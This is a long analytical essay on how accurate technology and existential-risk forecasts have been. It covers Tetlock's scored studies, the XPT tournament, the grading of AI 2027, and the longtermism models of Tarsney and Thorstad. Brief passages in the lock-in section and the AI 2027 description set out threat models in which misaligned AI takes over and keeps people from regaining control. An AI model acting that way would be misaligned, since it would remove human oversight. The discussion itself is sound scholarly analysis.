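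Methods that extend a measured trend seem to predict dates more accurately than unaided judgment. Both of the linked projects found this, and it fits Albright's explanation for the success of computing forecasts. But the trend has to be real and relevant. Kurzweil also extended trends, and Luu blames much of Kurzweil's poor record on extending them further than the evidence supported.

The studies don't settle whether experts forecast better than other people. Wise found almost no advantage, Fye and colleagues found that experts were better at predicting whether events would happen, and the 2018 study found that experts did worse, in a sample that came mainly from RAND. Luu attributes accurate forecasts to deep knowledge, but chose the knowledgeable people partly for their success. The studies also don't settle how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Fye and colleagues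 found that forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones, but the 2018 study compared only forecasts of ten years or more and allowed the longest ones the widest margin for error.

### How today's arguments compare

The older forecasts covered many technologies in little depth. Kahn and Wiener gave many of their innovations a single line, while Open Philanthropy staff spent thousands of hours on reports about AI alone. More work on one subject should improve the forecast. But a list of 100 innovations can eventually be scored by how many predictions were correct, while a single large claim can mostly be judged only as right or wrong. A broad survey also makes it easier to notice when another technology deserves more attention.

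Present-day forecasters are better at stating uncertainty. A Delphi study reported a range, but the range showed only how much the experts disagreed. If every panellist thought the date could be anywhere between 1975 and 2050 but wrote down 1990, the published range would be a single year. The AI surveys ask each person for several probabilities or dates, so they also record how uncertain each person is.

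Today's claims are most open to doubt when they predict social effects. Ogburn's committee asked how a machine that already existed would affect cotton workers, whereas the case for early work on transformative AI usually depends on the effects of a system that doesn't exist yet. One reader of Karnofsky's post doubted that Asimov's record tells us much about claims so much larger than his. The studies contain no more than a few forecasts of that size.

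Plans to check the results have improved too. Unusually, the organisers of Japan's surveys went back to check theirs. Open Philanthropy told its staff to write down probabilities so it could score them later, although Muehlhauser admitted that many of these forecasts were too imprecise to judge and that staff had only weak incentives to be accurate. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post thought that today's long reports might do worse than the science-fiction writers because their authors aim to look respectable. Arb's data collector replied that the science-fiction writers had a strong incentive too, to be entertaining.

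Karnofsky argues that AI forecasts are worth taking seriously even if, like Asimov's, only about half of the hard ones turn out right. That record is enough to rebut the view that all long-range forecasting is hopeless. But it doesn't give transformative AI a 50 percent chance, because a hit rate depends on which predictions a person chooses to make. Someone who mostly predicted better telephones would have a high hit rate, but that rate wouldn't help readers judge their forecast of a moon colony.

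Kahn and Wiener had a more modest reason for looking decades ahead. They thought that conditions more than five or ten years away were usually too uncertain to predict and set policy for, and that people often couldn't spot a problem early enough to plan for it. They valued long-range studies mainly as background for shorter-range ones, and as a reason to make plans flexible enough for policymakers to cope with whatever happened. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) likewise argues that a forecast doesn't have to be accurate to succeed. A hit rate of 45 percent is no great obstacle to early work of this kind, though it is a much stronger reason not to spend years preparing for one particular machine.

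## What scored probability forecasts show

Since the 1980s, some researchers have asked forecasters for probabilities and scored them once the outcomes were known, which was rarely possible with the older exercises. Most of their questions were about politics and covered only the next few years.

### Tetlock's study of expert judgment

Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. According to Muehlhauser's notes for Open Philanthropy, Tetlock asked each of them about four countries, two inside their field and two outside, and an average of about 17 outcomes per country. For each outcome, the forecasters usually gave probabilities to three possible futures, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same over the next five years. The options covered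 every possibility, so Tetlock knew how well a random guesser, the "dart-throwing chimp", would do.

In 2015 Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of these experts "declined toward chance five years out". The popular version is that experts do no better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser checked the published figures and found a smaller drop than he had assumed:

| Forecasts | Calibration score | Typical gap | Discrimination score | Variation predicted |
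|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

The typical gap is the square root of the calibration score. The discrimination score measures the ability to tell what will happen from what won't. Someone with no such ability scores 0, and each 0.01 corresponds to about 6 percent of the variation in outcomes. Experts' discrimination scores fell only about a fifth of the way toward 0. Non-experts' scores hardly fell, and their calibration improved.

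The "long-term" forecasts mostly covered three to five years, and the short-term ones covered one or two. Tetlock also asked for 10- and 25-year forecasts, but only a few of the 10-year ones had come due by 2005, so he couldn't show in the book how accuracy changes over longer periods. Experts' low accuracy even one or two years ahead is more discouraging than the decline after that. At that range they predicted only about a sixth of the variation, barely more than people from other fields did.

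Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, mostly asked about events one to six months away. By one measure, its superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. Ordinary forecasters were close to chance at 375 days. Muehlhauser thinks these results are compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, though a year is a short period to extrapolate from.

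### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The last of Tetlock's 25-year forecasts reached its end date in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the ones about which countries would declare nuclear weapons and which borders would change. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, since no one can be expected to predict who will be US president in 25 years.

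Thirteen people made nuclear forecasts in 1988, and 34 did so in 1997. Each group considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and estimated the chance that each would officially declare nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with steps of 10 percentage points. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if they said they had worked or written on the subject.

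These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | "No change" every time | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
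| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column shows the score of a hypothetical forecaster who knew in advance how many of the events would happen, but not which ones. No real forecaster in 1997 had that information, so beating this score is an achievement. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists had half the base-rate error.

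India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists gave these three countries an average 72 percent chance of becoming nuclear powers and gave the other countries 9 percent. Non-specialists gave 52 and 13 percent. When specialists put the chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists, even though specialists have a career interest in sounding the alarm. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away.

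Specialists had no advantage on borders. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave the changes that happened an average chance of only 37 percent, while non-specialists gave them 41 percent. Errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because people understand the engineering needed for a bomb much better than the causes of a secession. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to commentaries, presents the study as evidence against the common view that specialists in world politics struggle to beat well-informed generalists, but the study is evidence against that view only for nuclear weapons.

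The sample is also much smaller than the thousands of individual forecasts suggest. Three countries account for every nuclear success, and the same country often appears in both years and at all three distances. About 65 percent of answers were zero, partly because the scale had nothing between 0 and 10 percent. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they posed easy questions in a placid period of history.

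The results on nuclear war show how much a good score can depend on luck. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists' combined score for 10 and 25 years would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. There is only one outcome to observe, so nobody can find out whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky.

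Many of the forecasters also misjudged how risk adds up over time. If an event has the same independent chance *f* in every period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

An event with a 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period has a 41 percent chance of happening within 25 years. Most people who started with 10 percent or more gave later figures below what this formula implies, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first number. Nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. Raising the later forecasts to match it wouldn't have helped everywhere, because the average 25-year nuclear forecast was already 6 percentage points too high. The average border forecast was 3 points too low.

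Tetlock and colleagues then extended the errors to 50 and 100 years with a curve:

Brier score after *t* years = 1/(1 + (*t*/*α*)^(−*β*))

Here *α* is the number of years after which the score reaches 0.5, and *β* sets how steeply it rises. Fitted to just the nuclear specialists' scores of 0.02 after 5 years and 0.05 after 25, the curve gives about 0.11 after 100 years. In the full calculation, they also do much better than a 50-50 guess after 100 years, while the border forecasters' score matches that of a 50-50 guess just after 50 years. A 50-50 guess is very easy to beat on rare events, since answering zero every time also beats it. The curve also assumes that the rest of the century will be about as predictable as 1988 to 2022.

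### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Threats to the survival of humanity are hard to study this way, because a forecaster may have to wait most of a century for a score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find good stand-ins for long-run outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tried a different design. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that Tetlock works with, ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The 169 participants went through four stages:

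1. Everyone made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. Superforecasters and experts discussed the questions in separate teams and revised their answers.
3. The organisers put both kinds of forecaster into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each mixed team saw another team's arguments, and everyone gave final forecasts.

The organisers offered participants bonuses for giving persuasive reasons and for predicting each other's answers. They wanted to test whether skill at predicting other people's answers could be an early sign of reliability, decades before the outcomes are known.

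The main results are in Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). A "catastrophe" here means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. For the AI rows, the experts are the ones who specialised in AI:

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
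| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who thought AI was especially dangerous also tended to estimate higher risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may come from a general outlook rather than from knowledge of AI. The people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates for every risk. That could mean they had better judgment, or only that they knew what most people thought.

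Four months of discussion barely moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because the risk of an embarrassing correction was so far off, than that they weighed evidence methodically, which would make the lack of movement puzzling. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

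Participants suggested more ordinary reasons in the comments on the 2023 announcement. One said that teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. The same person described the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comment threads could ever have settled such complicated disagreements. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

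The experts' median forecast describes only the people who agreed to take part, and a different recruitment method might have produced a different gap between experts and superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees expected a weaker effect on people who had already thought about the subject or were used to working with probabilities. A commenter answered that even a thousandfold effect would change the conclusions completely. Until someone runs the same test on experts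 and superforecasters, it is hard to know how much weight to give the difference between 3 percent and 0.4 percent.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

Most of the tournament's 172 questions are still open, but 38 had known answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the results. Three of the questions were about test scores for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). A fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which happened in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

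| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these results at least twice as much probability as the other group did. The four questions aren't independent, because language models improved faster than either group expected and this affected all four. The results are closer to one surprise, which would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the questions were independent.

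Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

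Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked around the third percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that kept moving as before. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

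The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so good short-range forecasters were about as worried about extinction as bad ones.

This could mean that short-range skill doesn't carry over to the long run, but the data can't show that yet. Nobody knows the outcomes for 2100, so the test could only check whether people with better short-range scores gave different long-range forecasts. The best forecasters could disagree with one another while some of them are right. Most participants were also good forecasters, so there was little variation in skill to correlate with their long-range forecasts. And a score averaged over questions about bioweapons, hydrogen and language models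 may be a poor measure of how well someone understands AI.

### Newer forecasts and the grading of *AI 2027*

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. By spring 2026 its experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had the previous summer. That change doesn't measure their accuracy, but the panel's question about a Millennium Prize Problem may already have an answer. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts under the question's rules, a forecaster who said 81 percent gets a Brier score of 0.04 and one who said 30 percent gets 0.49.

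In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Todd had an interest in this result, because he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also counted his own forecasts among those that were too slow. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster found that a January prediction of the length of software task AI could manage in 2026 was already clearly too low by early March.

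The most detailed test so far is of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. It follows a single path, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so on balance they expected events to happen later than in the scenario.

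AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of actual progress with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Each numerical prediction gets a multiplier, which is 1 if progress is on schedule and 0.5 if it is half as fast. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario predicted that a leading company would reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value by October, after roughly six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent.

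Together, these gave a pace of about 65 percent. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the AI Futures Project averaged within each subject first. A plain average of all 15 would have been 75 percent and the median 84 percent, both more flattering to the project.

Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were also correct, such as AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but were unreliable in practice. Some of these predictions were easy, though, and the project admits that one long passage about how companies train AI was already true when it was published. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but by early 2026 the project thought the real lead was two months at most.

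By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. In November they estimated from METR's report that the speed-up in AI progress due to AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario. That estimate covers only one measure. In February the project had marked a closely related measure, how much AI speeds up research on AI software, as behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its own estimate of where that measure stood in early 2025. The scenario's most important prediction is therefore one of the hardest to score.

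The AI Futures Project grades its own predictions, so outside checks are useful. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the project's models in 2025 and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive than the models predicted, partly because of research bottlenecks and government intervention. A year later, one of its forecasters, who had found the scenario far-fetched, wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. *AI 2027 tracker*, a separate project, lists evidence for and against each prediction, though it relies partly on the AI Futures Project's grades.

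### From three years to thirty

One way to read these results is that forecasters expect too little change, so people should move their dates for advanced AI closer. The repeated upward revisions support this. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be surprised in both directions about equally often, and people who keep having to revise the same way were probably too cautious to begin with. But as a general rule about technology it doesn't hold:

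| Subject | Years ahead | How much change forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 25 | Slightly too much |
| Border changes | 25 | Slightly too little |
| AI test scores and the Olympiad | Up to 3 | Far too little |
| Clean hydrogen and carbon capture | About 2 | Far too much |
| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | 1 | Somewhat too much (88 percent, against 81) |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | 1 | Far too little (about half of what happened) |

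Forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, but these errors come from a few years in which the technology did unusually well, so a correction based on them could easily go too far. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to win the Olympiad gold medal in 2035, 13 years later, and the median expert expected it in 2030, eight years later. It took about three years. If every forecast were too slow by the same factor as the superforecasters' was, something they expected in 30 years would arrive in about seven. One contest for school students isn't enough evidence for that conclusion, particularly since the forecasts about hydrogen would have supported the opposite one.

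Errors this large can also be read as showing that the forecasts are too unreliable to rely on heavily. If skilled forecasters give a 2 percent chance to something that happens within three years, their figure for 2100 must be far less reliable, since it depends on many more developments and nobody has been able to correct the forecasters along the way. This is a strong reason to distrust the exact numbers. A plan that makes sense at a 3 percent risk of extinction but not at 0.4 percent depends on a difference that neither group has shown it can measure.

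It is a weaker reason to ignore the forecasts altogether. The nuclear specialists identified the right countries 25 years ahead, under poor conditions and with little time to think. Their advantage was already visible after ten years, which suggests that early accuracy can help predict later accuracy within the same subject. However, they were judging known countries, many with known weapons programmes, while a forecast of transformative AI concerns something that has never happened. Subject knowledge also didn't help the border specialists. Anyone who rejects the forecasts still has to decide how much to prepare, and that decision implicitly relies on a forecast.

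For AI, forecasters may best use the scored record by widening their range of dates and then shifting it somewhat earlier. How far to shift it is a matter of judgment, because the record covers only a few years and its questions overlap heavily.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute can check whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight. One question asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. If he doesn't, both groups will have almost perfect Brier scores. If he does, they will score 0.98 and 0.83, which are both terrible and fairly close together. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for rare, extreme events because it penalizes confident misses more heavily. This score is the negative natural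 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, it would separate the groups more clearly, with 4.6 for the superforecasters and 2.4 for the experts.

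## Arguing that an effect will last into the distant future

Electricity changed almost everyone's life, but someone who brought a town its first power station five years early made a difference for only about five years, after which the town would have had one anyway. Thinking about a technology before it arrives can have the same limit. Even if the technology's effects last, the early work matters to the distant future only if the difference it makes lasts too.

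### A yearly chance of losing the gain

Suppose some early work makes every later year better by an amount *v*, and each year there is a chance *r* that something cancels the improvement for good. The improvement is certain in the first year and has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving to the second. Adding up all the years gives an expected total of

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*

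If *r* is 1 in 1,000, the work is worth 1,000 years of *v* on average. The improvement has an even chance of being gone within 693 years and a 1 percent chance of lasting more than 4,600.

An effect that lasts 50,000 years on average needs a yearly risk of ending, *r*, of 1 in 50,000, and a rate that low is hard to confirm from history. An effect has an 82 percent chance of surviving two centuries if its yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and a 99.6 percent chance if the risk is 1 in 50,000. Survival from 1826 until today is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate, although the lower rate makes the work 50 times as valuable.

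An improvement can also lose its importance because it is undone or because it would have happened anyway. Suppose a campaign wins a good law. If the yearly chance of repeal is 1 percent and the yearly chance that the law would have passed without the campaign is 4 percent, *r* is 5 percent. The campaign's effect then lasts 20 years on average, rather than the 100 it would last if repeal were the only risk.

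### Tarsney's comparison

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), used a fuller version of this model to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on the possible effects on the far future. The paper compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is a health programme in poor countries, such as vitamin A supplements, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is work to prevent human extinction, such as research on dangerous new pathogens. Tarsney counts only the value that extinction prevention adds more than 1,000 years from now, and mostly chooses assumptions that make it look worse.

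The harshest assumption is about *p*, the amount by which $1 million raises the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years. Tarsney imagines everyone on Earth working on survival for that whole period and raising the chance by one percentage point. They would work about 10¹⁶ hours. At that rate, the 20,000 hours that $1 million pays for would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

If humanity stays on Earth and has 6 billion healthy years of life annually, the research adds an average of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6,000,000,000, or 0.00012, healthy years per year. To match the health programme, that gain would have to last about 83 million years, so *r* must be below 1.2 in 100 million. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding. If humans died out, the yearly chance that another intelligent species would evolve to replace them may alone be higher than that.

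But the result is very different under less harsh assumptions. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system supported 100 times as much value as it does today, the gain would have to last only about 167 years.

In Tarsney's other model, people begin to settle the stars in 1,000 years. They spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports an average of 300 million people. The expected gain is then

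*p* × ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*t*)) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *v*ₑ is the yearly value of life on Earth, *v*ₛ is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars settled by time *t*. The last term is the chance that nothing has yet cancelled the difference. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the health programme's:

| Yearly chance of losing the difference | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
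|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 449 billion |

With settlement, the research does more good than the health programme once *r* is below about 1 in 7,400. Below that, making *r* ten times smaller makes the total benefit about 10,000 times larger, because the difference lasts ten times as long on average, and in that time settlers travel ten times as far and reach a thousand times as many stars. The growth slows after 1.3 million years, when settlers have filled the Milky Way and have to cross much emptier space.

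Nobody knows *r*, and using an average value for it would underestimate how long the effect is likely to last on average, because low rates allow very long durations. If *r* is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the effect's expected duration is either 100 or 10,000 years, for an average of 5,050. Using the average of the two rates, about 1 in 200, would give only 198 years.

Tarsney therefore asks how little confidence in a favourable future would be enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles the stars, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is then a millionth or less. Together these give a one-in-a-million chance of the table's figure of 47 million, so the research is still worth 47 times as much as the health programme. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround each star with computers running 10²⁵ happy simulated lives makes the research worth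 more than 150 billion times as much.

Many people suspect a mistake when such small chances decide what to do, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Even without the simulated lives, the money has to save humanity and the future has to be one of the favourable ones, and the probability of both is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Tarsney suggests measuring the problem by how much probability one has to ignore, starting from the very best and worst outcomes, before the health programme looks better. For someone who thinks that *p* is 10⁻⁷ and that settlement and low risk are each more likely than not, that amount may be 10⁻⁸ or more. A reviewer of the paper thought the chance of the most extreme scenarios might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considered overconfident.

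The two small probabilities deserve different treatment. *p* is small partly because we look at one donor at a time, and it grows if many donors give. But donations can't change whether interstellar settlement is possible. If the case depends on a one-in-a-million chance that the universe allows enormous futures, everyone who ever contributes is making the same bet. Tarsney concludes that the difficulty of prediction is a serious but not fatal problem for longtermism, and that the case is borderline for someone wary of tiny probabilities.

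### What could make a difference last

It is easy to make a trivial difference that lasts. Tarsney's example is burying an object that doesn't corrode, which will probably still be there in a million years. People have proposed three main mechanisms that could make an important difference last.

Extinction is the simplest example of a lasting effect. The dodo died out in the seventeenth century and has stayed extinct, though an American company is now trying to engineer a bird like it. Human extinction would be harder to undo, because that would take a new intelligent species or visitors from elsewhere. Tarsney assumes that the chance of either is at most one in a million per year, but admits that plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise in the universe differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. Survival is much less secure than extinction, because preventing a disaster this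 century does nothing to stop the next one. The *r* for preventing disasters therefore consists mostly of later risks to humanity.

Bostrom's 1997 track hypothesis describes another way an effect could last. He imagined two religions, A and B, one of which will arise in any civilisation like ours, with roughly equal probability. The one that arises gains converts and uses new technology to keep them. As it grows stronger it becomes better at growing, until it controls the Earth and starts converting the rest of the universe into whatever it values. Which religion wins matters enormously, though small differences in the starting point no longer matter much once one has begun to win.

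Bostrom argues that technology gives people more power to make the world match their desires, and may eventually let them change those desires to fit what they want to want. If influential people share only a few of these deepest desires, civilisation may have only a few possible end states. His candidates include the greatest total pleasure, the greatest possible reproduction, and annihilation, whether or not anybody wants it.

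He called this a fragment of an argument that would need a book. Its weakest part is the claim that the deepest desires are few, since people with more power over their own minds might want more varied things. The hypothesis also allows for a single track, in which case nothing anyone does now affects the destination. Even with several tracks, most early work would have no lasting effect, because it would only change the speed or details of the journey. The hypothesis supports early work only for people who can tell where the tracks divide and can influence which one civilisation takes.

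Lock-in, a state of society that is very hard to leave, doesn't require all civilisations to behave alike. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to bring a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. Their list includes these, each of which might last for a different reason:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take over. If they are much more capable than people, they could prevent people from ever regaining control.
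- Whoever controls superintelligence takes over. Dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders, but a ruler with obedient machines would need far fewer of them.
- A set of values becomes locked in. A government could build AI systems that enforce its values and train their successors to do the same.
- Governments settle the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Those who benefit from the first rules would have the means to defend them.

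In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in more detail that lock-in could last a very long time. Dictators die and their successors reinterpret their wishes, but a machine could store a detailed record of someone's values, keep many copies and correct any errors by comparing them. They concluded that institutions run by such machines could pursue the same values for millions of years or longer, if nobody more powerful interfered. No institution so far has lasted even 10,000 years. Storing values this way would remove some familiar causes of change, but rivals could still defeat the institution, and its machines could apply the stored values badly to situations that nobody foresaw.

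Lock-in may not favour the people who plan for it. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, agree that values could become locked in, but think concern for the far future is unlikely to be among them, because people favour themselves and those close to them. As with preventing extinction, preventing a bad lock-in may not have a lasting effect, because somebody else can try again a century later. Tarsney argues that reforms of institutions and values probably last less well than survival does, because later generations can more easily undo them or achieve them independently. That argument would be weaker if advanced AI made permanent institutions possible.

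### Thorstad's objection

Many people who want to prevent extinction also think that the risk is high. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the two views fit together badly. Let each century of human life be worth *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

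At a risk of 20 percent per century, this is only 4*v*. In this model, humanity probably won't last five hundred years, though it could in principle last a billion.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity survives, it gets this century's *v* plus the expected value of all later centuries, which adds up to *v*/*r*. Therefore

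gain = *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on the size of the risk. If *r* is 20 percent and *f* is 1 percent, this century's risk falls to 19.8 percent. The chance of survival rises by 0.002, and survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.01*v*. If *r* is 2 percent, the chance rises by only 0.0002, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.01*v*. Even removing this century's risk would gain just one *v*. The large gap between the extinction estimates of experts and superforecasters would make no difference to these gains.

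One percent of a century's value is still a great deal. Eight billion people live a total of 800 billion years in a century, so 0.01*v* is 8 billion years of life. Gaining that much through health programmes as good as Tarsney's would cost $800 billion, if they kept doing as much good per dollar. But Thorstad is attacking the claim that reducing the risk has *astronomical* value, which would make even minute reductions better than almost anything else. In this model, cutting the risk by one trillionth gains less than a year of life.

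The obvious reply is that future centuries may be worth more than this one. Thorstad worked out the gain from cutting this century's risk by 10 percent if the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, to the number's square, or to its cube:

| Value of later centuries | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear growth | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
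| Quadratic growth | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic growth | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth helps optimists far more than pessimists. Cubic growth also requires settlers to start soon and keep spreading in all directions for many centuries, yet demographers expect the population to shrink. Reducing risk in every future century also adds surprisingly little value. Permanently cutting the risk per century from 20 percent to 18 percent would add about 0.56*v*.

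### A dangerous period followed by safety

Thorstad's result depends on using the same *r* for now and for later. A high *r* means there is a lot of risk to remove, but also that humanity won't last long afterwards. If the risk is high now and very low later, both factors favour early work. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous stage the "time of perils". Tarsney's model avoids the problem because it treats the next 1,000 years separately. In *Summary*, a short account of Tarsney's paper, Thornley points out that this makes the model compatible with a fall in risk during that period.

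If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the risk then falls to *r*ₗ for good, the gain becomes

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ

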